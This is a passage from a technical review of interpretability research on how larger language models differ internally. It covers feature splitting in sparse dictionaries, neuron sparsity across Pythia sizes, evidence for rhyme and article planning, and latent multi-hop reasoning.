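A rival explanation is that many narrow features are combinations created by the dictionary's training. Suppose a model represents Paris by adding a "city" direction and a "France" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. A dictionary with a feature for each direction uses two active features, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with a single "French city" feature, halfway between the two directions, uses only one, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the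 combined feature has a smaller sparsity penalty. A large dictionary has room for many such combinations, so it could contain "French city", "Italian city" and "Spanish city" features even if the model only adds a city direction to a country direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first, and found that features from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They also stitched together dictionaries of different sizes to show that dictionaries are incomplete. These results cast doubt on the idea that any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. Leask and colleagues suggest either choosing a dictionary size that suits the task or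 looking for a different method.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the broad features that remain through feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broad one should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for cities in general and another for Paris. A text about Paris would normally activate both. But if the "Paris" direction shifts during training to include the general city direction, the "Paris" feature is enough and the "city" feature can stay inactive. The "city" feature then has an unexplained exception, even if the model represents Paris as a city like any other.

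*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for splitting and absorption using features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. To detect splitting, the researchers trained probes limited to $k$ dictionary features and looked for a jump in F1 when they raised $k$ by one. F1 combines precision, the proportion of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the proportion of true cases that it finds. Going from one feature to two raised F1 significantly for the letter L, which suggests that two features shared the task, but hardly changed it for N.

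Splitting and absorption were both more common in dictionaries with fewer active features per token, and absorption was also more common in wider dictionaries. A researcher who uses a wider dictionary for a larger model may therefore find more exceptions in its broad features and wrongly conclude that the larger model has more fragmented concepts.

### Neurons in seven sizes of Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed individual neurons instead of using dictionaries. They studied seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested more than 100 features in ten categories, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. For each feature, they trained linear probes that could use at most $k$ neurons from one layer, and lowered $k$ in steps from 256 to 1. If a probe with one neuron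 works as well as a probe with many, the model represents the feature sparsely.

On average, the larger models represented features more sparsely, but the trend differed between categories:

- **Programming languages and facts about people** became sparser with size. Single neurons identified some of them well only in models above a certain size.
- **Parts of speech and compound words** such as "social security" changed little.
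- **Some of the simplest properties of the text** were sparsest in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations. Under the quantisation hypothesis, models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger models learn more of them. Common features such as parts of speech are then present at every size, while rarer ones appear only in larger models. The other explanation is that larger models replace one neuron for a broad concept with several neurons for narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, though this is a conjecture rather than a measurement.

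Splitting a broad concept into finer features could make the larger model appear worse at representing it. Suppose a small model has a neuron for cities with precision 0.90 and recall 0.95, for an F1 of 0.92. If the larger model has separate neurons for capitals, ports and resorts, its best single neuron might have precision 1.00 but recall 0.40, for an F1 of 0.57. A probe using all three neurons would restore most of the score.

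But superposition can also produce a low score for one neuron and a high score for several. In Pythia 1B, three neurons together identified "social security" almost perfectly, although each also responded to many unrelated phrases. To distinguish the two cases, Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If narrower neurons have divided a concept between them, usually only one should respond to each example, whereas in superposition several respond at once.

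The labels on narrow neurons can also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports, but most responded to anything about the sport, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

An ablation experiment suggests that individual neurons matter less in larger models. Switching off a neuron that responds to French text raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The larger model might divide French among narrower neurons, or it might have several neurons that do the same job. Each neuron might also contribute less because the larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one.

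The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of model splitting. For each model, Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out score across the layers, which favours models with more layers. Neurons also miss most of the features that dictionaries find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared a random sample of features from Sonnet's smallest dictionary with neurons in earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When a feature moves from many neurons to one as models grow, the larger model may only be storing it differently, because the smaller model could have drawn the same distinction with a combination of neurons.

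### Larger models need larger dictionaries

If larger models divide concepts more finely, a dictionary should need more features to describe their activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested this on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Their dictionaries kept only the 32 most active features for each token, which avoided having to choose a penalty coefficient for each model. Larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly than in smaller models.

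For GPT-4 itself, the researchers fitted a law for the error as a function of the number of features $n$ and the number active per token. With 32 active features, their law simplifies to approximately

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20,$$

where $L$ is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary fails to explain. Doubling the number of features removes about 11 per cent of the first term. Going from one million to 16 million features lowers the total error only from about 0.36 to 0.30. The second term would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that it could come from unstructured noise or from structure of a kind that their dictionaries can't represent.

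Their result is compatible with finer concepts in larger models, but reconstruction error doesn't measure how fine a concept is. Larger models may have more features active at once, so a limit of 32 active features would leave more of them out. A wider residual stream is also harder to reconstruct with the same number of active features. A limit of 32 allows one feature for every 16 dimensions in a stream with 512 dimensions, but only one for every 160 in a stream with 5,120.

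A low error also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has captured what matters for the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature dictionary. On a scale where 0 per cent is the loss with those activations set to zero and 100 per cent is GPT-4's normal loss, the dictionary scored 98.2 per cent. But the resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. What the dictionary missed could well include many fine distinctions.

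### Holding the dictionary fixed

Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 3, allows a more controlled comparison. It covers models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). At four layers in each model, chosen at about the same relative depths, residual-stream dictionaries come in four widths from about 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features per token. The researchers scaled the activations in the same way before training. The paper does not test whether larger models have finer features, and it lists feature splitting among the problems that still need work. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has made basic research on such dictionaries a lower priority but hopes others will find the collection useful.

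Using the same dictionary width for every model would not be enough to show whether larger models divide concepts more finely. If the rule from Sonnet also holds for Gemma, whether a concept gets its own feature depends mainly on how common it is in the text and on the number of live features. Dictionaries of equal width might then contain features for much the same concepts in the 270-million-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, even if the larger model represents many more distinctions. The extra distinctions would be lost in the reconstruction error.

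Researchers could learn more by widening the dictionary for each model and testing what the new features do. Suppose a "city" feature splits into "capital", "port" and "resort" in both the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 models. Researchers could steer each model with each narrow feature and measure the change in next-word probabilities. If the "port" feature raises the probability of words about ships only in the larger model, that model uses a distinction that the smaller one doesn't. If the three features have the same effects as each other in the smaller model, its split probably reflects clusters in the text or the sparsity penalty.

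Such a test also needs a baseline for chance differences. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and made a dictionary for each. They matched every feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, and the median correlation between matched features was 0.72. Two models of different sizes would have to differ by more than these two did before size could be the explanation. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the dictionaries split the same concepts differently. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained from several random starting points, which would help estimate how much of the difference comes from the dictionaries alone.

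Even a clear result could be due to the amount of training text rather than model size, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was trained on seven times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter one. A rare distinction may appear too seldom in the smaller model's training text for a model of any size to learn it. Running the same test on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text, would separate the effect of model size from that of training text.

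## Do larger models plan ahead when they write?

A language model could write a rhyming couplet by choosing plausible words until the second line is nearly finished and only then looking for a rhyme. It could also choose the rhyme early and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so we can't tell from the text alone which one the model used.

Researchers have looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Several signs of planning increase with model size, but findings differ on how large a model has to be before it plans.

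### The "rabbit" couplet

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise instead.

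When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. Steering at other tokens had no effect.

The injections of "rabbit" and "green" described earlier worked in 70 per cent of cases, and they could also change the rest of the line. For example, Haiku normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

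However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems. They showed that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they did not repeat the experiment on a smaller model, so their results don't show whether this ability depends on size.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen divide latent planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token, as when Haiku's "rabbit" features lead it to write "rabbit" at the end of the line. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, as when the "rabbit" features lead it to write "like" in the middle of the line.

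A model can represent a word it will write later without using that representation to choose the words before it. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and is about to write "is Austin". It may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model doesn't need to represent Austin to write "is".

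A probe that predicts a later word doesn't establish either kind of planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, a model computes something early because it will be useful later. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. A feature for cooking might help to predict "oven" now and "bake" five words later. The paper compared models with others trained without signals from later tokens, and found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favours breadcrumbs for Gemma 2, because pre-cached features contributed less to predictions of the next few tokens than features that served the immediate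 prediction did.

Hanna and Ameisen also show how a successful probe can be misleading. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, this switched the story to the other prompt's animal in less than 10 per cent of cases. The wording before the animal's name wasn't specific to that animal either. For example, one model wrote about a "small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals. The models may still have stored the choice across several tokens, in which case replacing the activations at one of them would not be enough to change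 it.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The main task in the Qwen3 study tests backward planning over a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant" and "a" if it is going to say "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects; 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article.

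All five models chose "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models never chose "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct. The size a model needs depends on the task. When models had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many animals remained, the 8-billion-parameter model always chose correctly.

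Recall may also make the change look more sudden than it is. It counts only the more probable article, so a model that raised the probability of "an" from 10 to 45 per cent would still score zero.

To test whether the models used the coming noun to choose the article before it, the researchers looked for features that were active on the last token of the prompt and represented that noun. They set these planning features to zero in examples that a model got right and multiplied them by five in examples it got wrong. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct article. Multiplying them raised it sharply, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects of the planning features occurred almost entirely in the "an" examples, where the model has to overcome its preference for the more common "a".

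Two simpler explanations could account for this result. The first is that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the direction for "an", so strengthening one directly promotes the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The intervention then hurt as often as it helped, which means most of the effect passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is hard to rule out for this example, but much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models also used planning features.

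The interventions also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which Hanna and Ameisen describe as having nascent planning mechanisms. These models had many active planning features when they chose "an" correctly and noticeably fewer when they failed. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have much the same mechanism as the largest one but activate it less reliably.

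Better planning may not explain the whole trend. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb in the animal task, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to fit it, while the smaller models ignored the grammar. Larger models therefore give more weight to agreement even when the verb is already written and there is nothing left to plan, which could explain some of their advantage in choosing the verb.

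Hanna and Ameisen found a similar trend in a small test in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun. The right measure word depends on the noun, so horses and paintings take different ones. They wrote ten sentences and swapped the planning features between them. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the rate generally rose with model size. The effect was about half as large when other features were held fixed. For some nouns, the noun's own features may be close enough in meaning to the measure word to promote it directly.

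Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is hard to implement and lowers the loss only slightly. In their dataset, a model that ignored the noun and always gave "an" a probability of 23 per cent, its overall share, would have an average loss of 0.54 on each article. Perfect planning could lower the loss by at most that amount, and it would not lower it at all on most other tokens. During pre-training, the model also sees the correct article before it predicts the noun, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

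### Rhyming couplets in Qwen3

Planning a rhyme requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets and asked them to write the second. The share of second lines that rhymed rose with model size, reaching about 60 per cent at 14 billion parameters, or 80 per cent counting those that shared only a vowel.

The circuit the researchers found in the larger models looks more like improvisation than Haiku's does. A model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching end direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then brings features for the rhyming sound into the second line, where they promote a word that rhymes. When the researchers amplified the near-end features early in the line, models larger than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens sooner.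 When they suppressed these features, the same models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases. This is a substantial effect, since these models rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

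If the models also planned backward, the words they wrote while being steered towards a new rhyme should suit that rhyme better than the words they wrote without steering. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the model complete each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both sets of lines. Steering had changed the intermediate words in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models by more than random sampling would, but the new words were not clearly better suited to the new rhyme.

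A few circuits in the larger models contained something closer to Haiku's plan. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before Qwen3 14B had finished writing "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in fragments of children's stories and checked whether the model adapted its wording to fit the promoted word. One story then mentioned a cat "in the night", and steering towards "dream" sometimes produced "a recurring dream". Larger models adapted their wording more often. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 per cent of outputs made sense, contained the promoted word and adapted the wording before it.

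### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive, arguing that models plan ahead even at 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

Their method doesn't need a feature dictionary. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines of each kind and computed

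$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{pain} - \bar{x}_{sick}),$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is an average at one layer and one token position. They added $s$ to the residual stream at that single token and let the model write the second line. Gemma 2 9B normally followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick".

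Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test for backward planning. They deleted the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another rhyme for "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line set up the rhyme. All the models scored above chance.

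Some of this could come from the poem's subject. A first line about darkness may lead to a second line about darkness, which could end in "night" without any planning for sound. Steering largely removes this problem, because the first line then belongs to a different rhyme. Lines written under steering regenerated the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines regenerated theirs, so the models choose some words to fit a rhyme.

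The test doesn't establish how early they do so. If a model improvised most of the line and prepared only its last few words, such as "sun and rain", the shortened line would still favour "rain". Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B fit this description. Maar and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output under steering and recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually made a significant difference only towards its end. The circuit in Qwen3 is similar.

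The evidence that the smallest models plan ahead has a more basic weakness. Steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, where the activations still largely represent the word the model has just read. Changing "brick" into something like "pain" there might have the same effect as editing the prompt, which would also affect a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment.

Maar and colleagues also tested pairs of questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". When they steered the models from one answer towards the other, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Because the answers in each pair take different articles, the steering vector may also have pushed the models directly towards an article. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, they did not hold other features fixed to rule this out.

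An experiment on Gemma 3 27B comes closer to ruling out the possibility that the steering vector carries only the verb. A prompt stated that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. Steering the model towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" instead of "are" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt by hand, the model never wrote "1". On this prompt, the vector therefore carried the number as well as the verb, although the effect was much weaker across the full set of prompts.

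Planning a specific word, as Haiku did with "rabbit", seems harder than planning a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer couplets to end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. The probability of the target word changed by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models of different generations, tested on one line of verse.

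### Rhyme information that models encode but rarely use

The Haiku study found the plan at the newline. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether open models encode the coming rhyme there and whether they use that information. It covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions later no better than word frequencies did. The probes did much better in couplets, so the signal is specific to text in which a later word is partly fixed in advance.

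Ma and Rui compared models by how much more accurate a probe on the newline was than one on the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

Taking the difference between two positions in the same model is a sensible precaution, because both probes then have the same number of weights. But choosing the best layer still favours deeper models. The probe's target is also more predictable when a model rhymes more reliably, so the gap could grow with model size simply because larger models are better at rhyming.

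Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched the activations in all layers at once.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Switched after patching the last word of line one (%) | Switched after patching the newline (%) |
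|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also had readable information about the rhyme there, but replacing it made almost no difference to what they wrote. This is likely because attention copies the sound of the rhyming word into the newline, but later tokens get it directly from the rhyming word instead.

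Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed that, in early layers, the rhyme depended on the activation at the rhyming word. Around layer 30, the effect of patching that word dropped sharply and the effect of patching the newline rose. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where patching switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of second lines (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78).

The transfer depends on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of them direct at least 95 per cent of their attention to the rhyming word. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the rhyming word's activation replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The five heads together switched 57 per cent of the rhymes, which is about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random heads and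 the MLPs had no effect.

The patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. In Gemma 3 27B, the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs, and confidence intervals based on so few independent cases tend to be too narrow. The difference between models is better supported than the exact success rate. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on the largest model of each family using steering vectors, with ten rhymes and far more prompts. Steering at the newline again worked only in Gemma 3 27B, with a success rate of 85 to 95 per cent between layers 30 and 40. Maar and colleagues independently found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

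### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies agree more about how the models behave than about what counts as planning. All three tested Qwen3 14B on couplets and could change its rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, as do Hanna and Ameisen. Ma and Rui take the same result to mean that the model still depends on the rhyming word, so they look for a plan at the newline instead. Their test is stricter about where the plan must appear, but it doesn't cover backward planning.

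The studies disagree more about backward planning. Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little even at 14 billion parameters. The difference may come from the text available to the model during the test. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so a model could use it to find a rhyme even if the second line had prepared poorly for one. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to small amounts of preparation in the second. Hanna and Ameisen also steered with features chosen by a rule that missed many relevant ones, while Maar and colleagues used an average of activations, which includes whatever distinguishes the two rhymes.

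Both results would make sense if the models prepare for a rhyme mainly in the last few words. The near-end features in Qwen3, the phrase "in the night" and the two heads in Gemma 2 9B all support this explanation. Haiku, whose plan shaped the line from its beginning, would then be unusual among the models researchers have examined. But Anthropic chose its detailed example from cases where its method worked, so Haiku may not always plan that early.

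How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial problems and measured how much information their computation before each token contained about later tokens. In text generated by a grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, it covered tokens much further ahead, both with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction. Choosing "an" requires a model to look only one word ahead, so a model that does this correctly may not be able to plan a whole line.

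### Effects of size and of model family

Larger Qwen3 models produce "an" more often where it is correct, have more active planning features and rhyme a larger share of their couplets. Patching the rhyming word also has a greater effect on them. In all three model families that Ma and Rui tested, the rhyme is easier to decode at the newline in larger models. These trends support the claim that larger models prepare more for later words, at least up to 14 or 32 billion parameters.

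Gemma 2 9B uses the newline as a planning site, but Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not, so size can't be the deciding factor. Feature dictionaries show the same contrast between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It was also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active at the newline than on words with a different rhyme.

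Tokenisation is one possible reason for the difference between these model families. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma followed by a newline as a single token, while Gemma 3 treats them as two. But Gemma 3 4B and 12B do not use the newline, even though they have the same tokeniser as the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the remaining differences between the families are in architecture and training, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

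In the study by Maar and colleagues, instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and responded more strongly to steering than base models of the same size. In Qwen3, base models were slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", perhaps because instruction tuning emphasises arithmetic.

There is little evidence that larger models rhyme better because they plan at the newline. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, it still rhymed well because it could attend to the rhyming word in the first line. It failed only when they blocked attention to both. The second line led up to its rhyme best when both were available, so the newline contributes something. But among couplets that models rhymed reliably, rhymes were no better when the plan took effect earlier, and in some cases the second line's rhyming word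 came too soon.

There is better evidence that planning helps models choose between "a" and "an". Switching off the planning features made models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with examples they had got wrong. This suggests that the 14-billion-parameter model does better partly because it activates these features more reliably.

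## Do larger models carry out more reasoning steps internally?

Larger models usually have more layers, so they could carry out more reasoning steps in sequence before they output a token. Researchers mostly test this with multi-hop questions, in which a model has to find one fact and use it to look up another. They call the intermediate result the bridge entity. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the bridge entity is Texas.

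Models with only a few billion parameters can carry out two reasoning steps internally. Larger models are better at finding the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two steps, but there is little evidence that they chain more steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin partly through features for Texas and partly through a shortcut. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed its answer to Sacramento.

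Lindsey and colleagues could also disturb the two parts of the question separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" largely unchanged, as one would expect if Haiku works out the state and the type of answer separately and then combines them. When they swapped in places that are not US states, it took a stronger injection to change the answer, perhaps because these places fit the circuit less well.

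The swaps show that Haiku uses the Texas step, but they don't measure how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. A strong enough injection of "California" could override the shortcut even if it normally contributes a lot.

Much smaller models also seem to take two steps, so two-step reasoning alone doesn't distinguish small models from large ones. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs. Anthropic reports using open-source tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Neuronpedia's public website *Circuit Tracer* includes a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2 2B. That model has 26 layers, which is more than enough for two steps.

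### Knowing facts and combining them

A larger model can answer more two-hop questions without combining facts any better. Suppose a small model knows 60 per cent of single facts and a large one knows 90 per cent, and that knowing one fact in a question is independent of knowing the other. Suppose also that each model correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions for which it knows both facts, and no others. The small model then answers 22 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, and the large one 49 per cent.

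Among multi-hop questions whose separate facts a model knows, the proportion it answers incorrectly is called the compositionality gap. Press and colleagues found in 2023 that this gap does not shrink as models grow, because accuracy on single facts improves faster than accuracy on multi-hop questions.

Shortcuts also make accuracy a poor measure of reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might correctly answer "the United States" only because her name often appears near that country's name in the training text. A larger model has probably memorized more such associations, so it could be more accurate without doing any more reasoning.

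### Two hops in three sizes of Llama 2

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measured each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the first hop is to the singer, Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), and the second is to his mother, Lula.

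The test of the first hop used the logit lens at the end of the song title "Superstition" to measure the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It checked whether this probability was higher than in a prompt about "Thriller", which has a different singer. A second version kept "Superstition" but changed the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of".

To test the second hop, they shifted the activation $x$ at the same position slightly towards Stevie Wonder:

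$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x R(x),$$

where $R$ is the logarithm of the probability from the first test and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the proportion of prompts that passed each test at the best layer. Chance is 0.50 in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
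|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, other song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, other relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The number of question types that passed the first-hop test more than 80 per cent of the time when the song was changed rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For the second hop, the number fell from 10 to 5.

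The improvement in the first hop may come from larger models knowing more facts, since the prompts were not limited to facts that all three models knew. The flat result for the second hop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test records only whether a tiny shift moves the predictions in the right direction, so it would miss a larger effect in a larger model.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model passed both tests on the same prompt. When the song was changed, the 7-billion-parameter model passed both in up to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. But multiplying its pass rates on the two tests gives 45 per cent, so passing one test may not make passing the other much more likely.

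### Hopping too late

If a model is tested only on questions whose separate facts it knows, its wrong answers are less likely to come from missing knowledge. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models this way in *Hopping Too Late*, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model also gave the right answer when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

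The researchers located each step with Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe one of its own activations in words. They insert the activation into a prompt that contains short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, and let the model continue the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the activation contains the bridge entity.

When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the end of "Imagine" in the lower layers, and the answer at the last token of the prompt several layers later. Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they find the bridge entity too late, because the upper layers might not contain the fact about Lennon's spouse even if the lower layers do.

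Back-patching tests this idea by recording an activation at a later layer, then running the same prompt again with that activation inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The model can then process its intermediate result with layers it has already passed. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered questions, and the percentage of failures that back-patching could fix.

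| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable | Answer readable | Fixed by patching end of first hop (%) | Fixed by patching end of prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63 | 62 |

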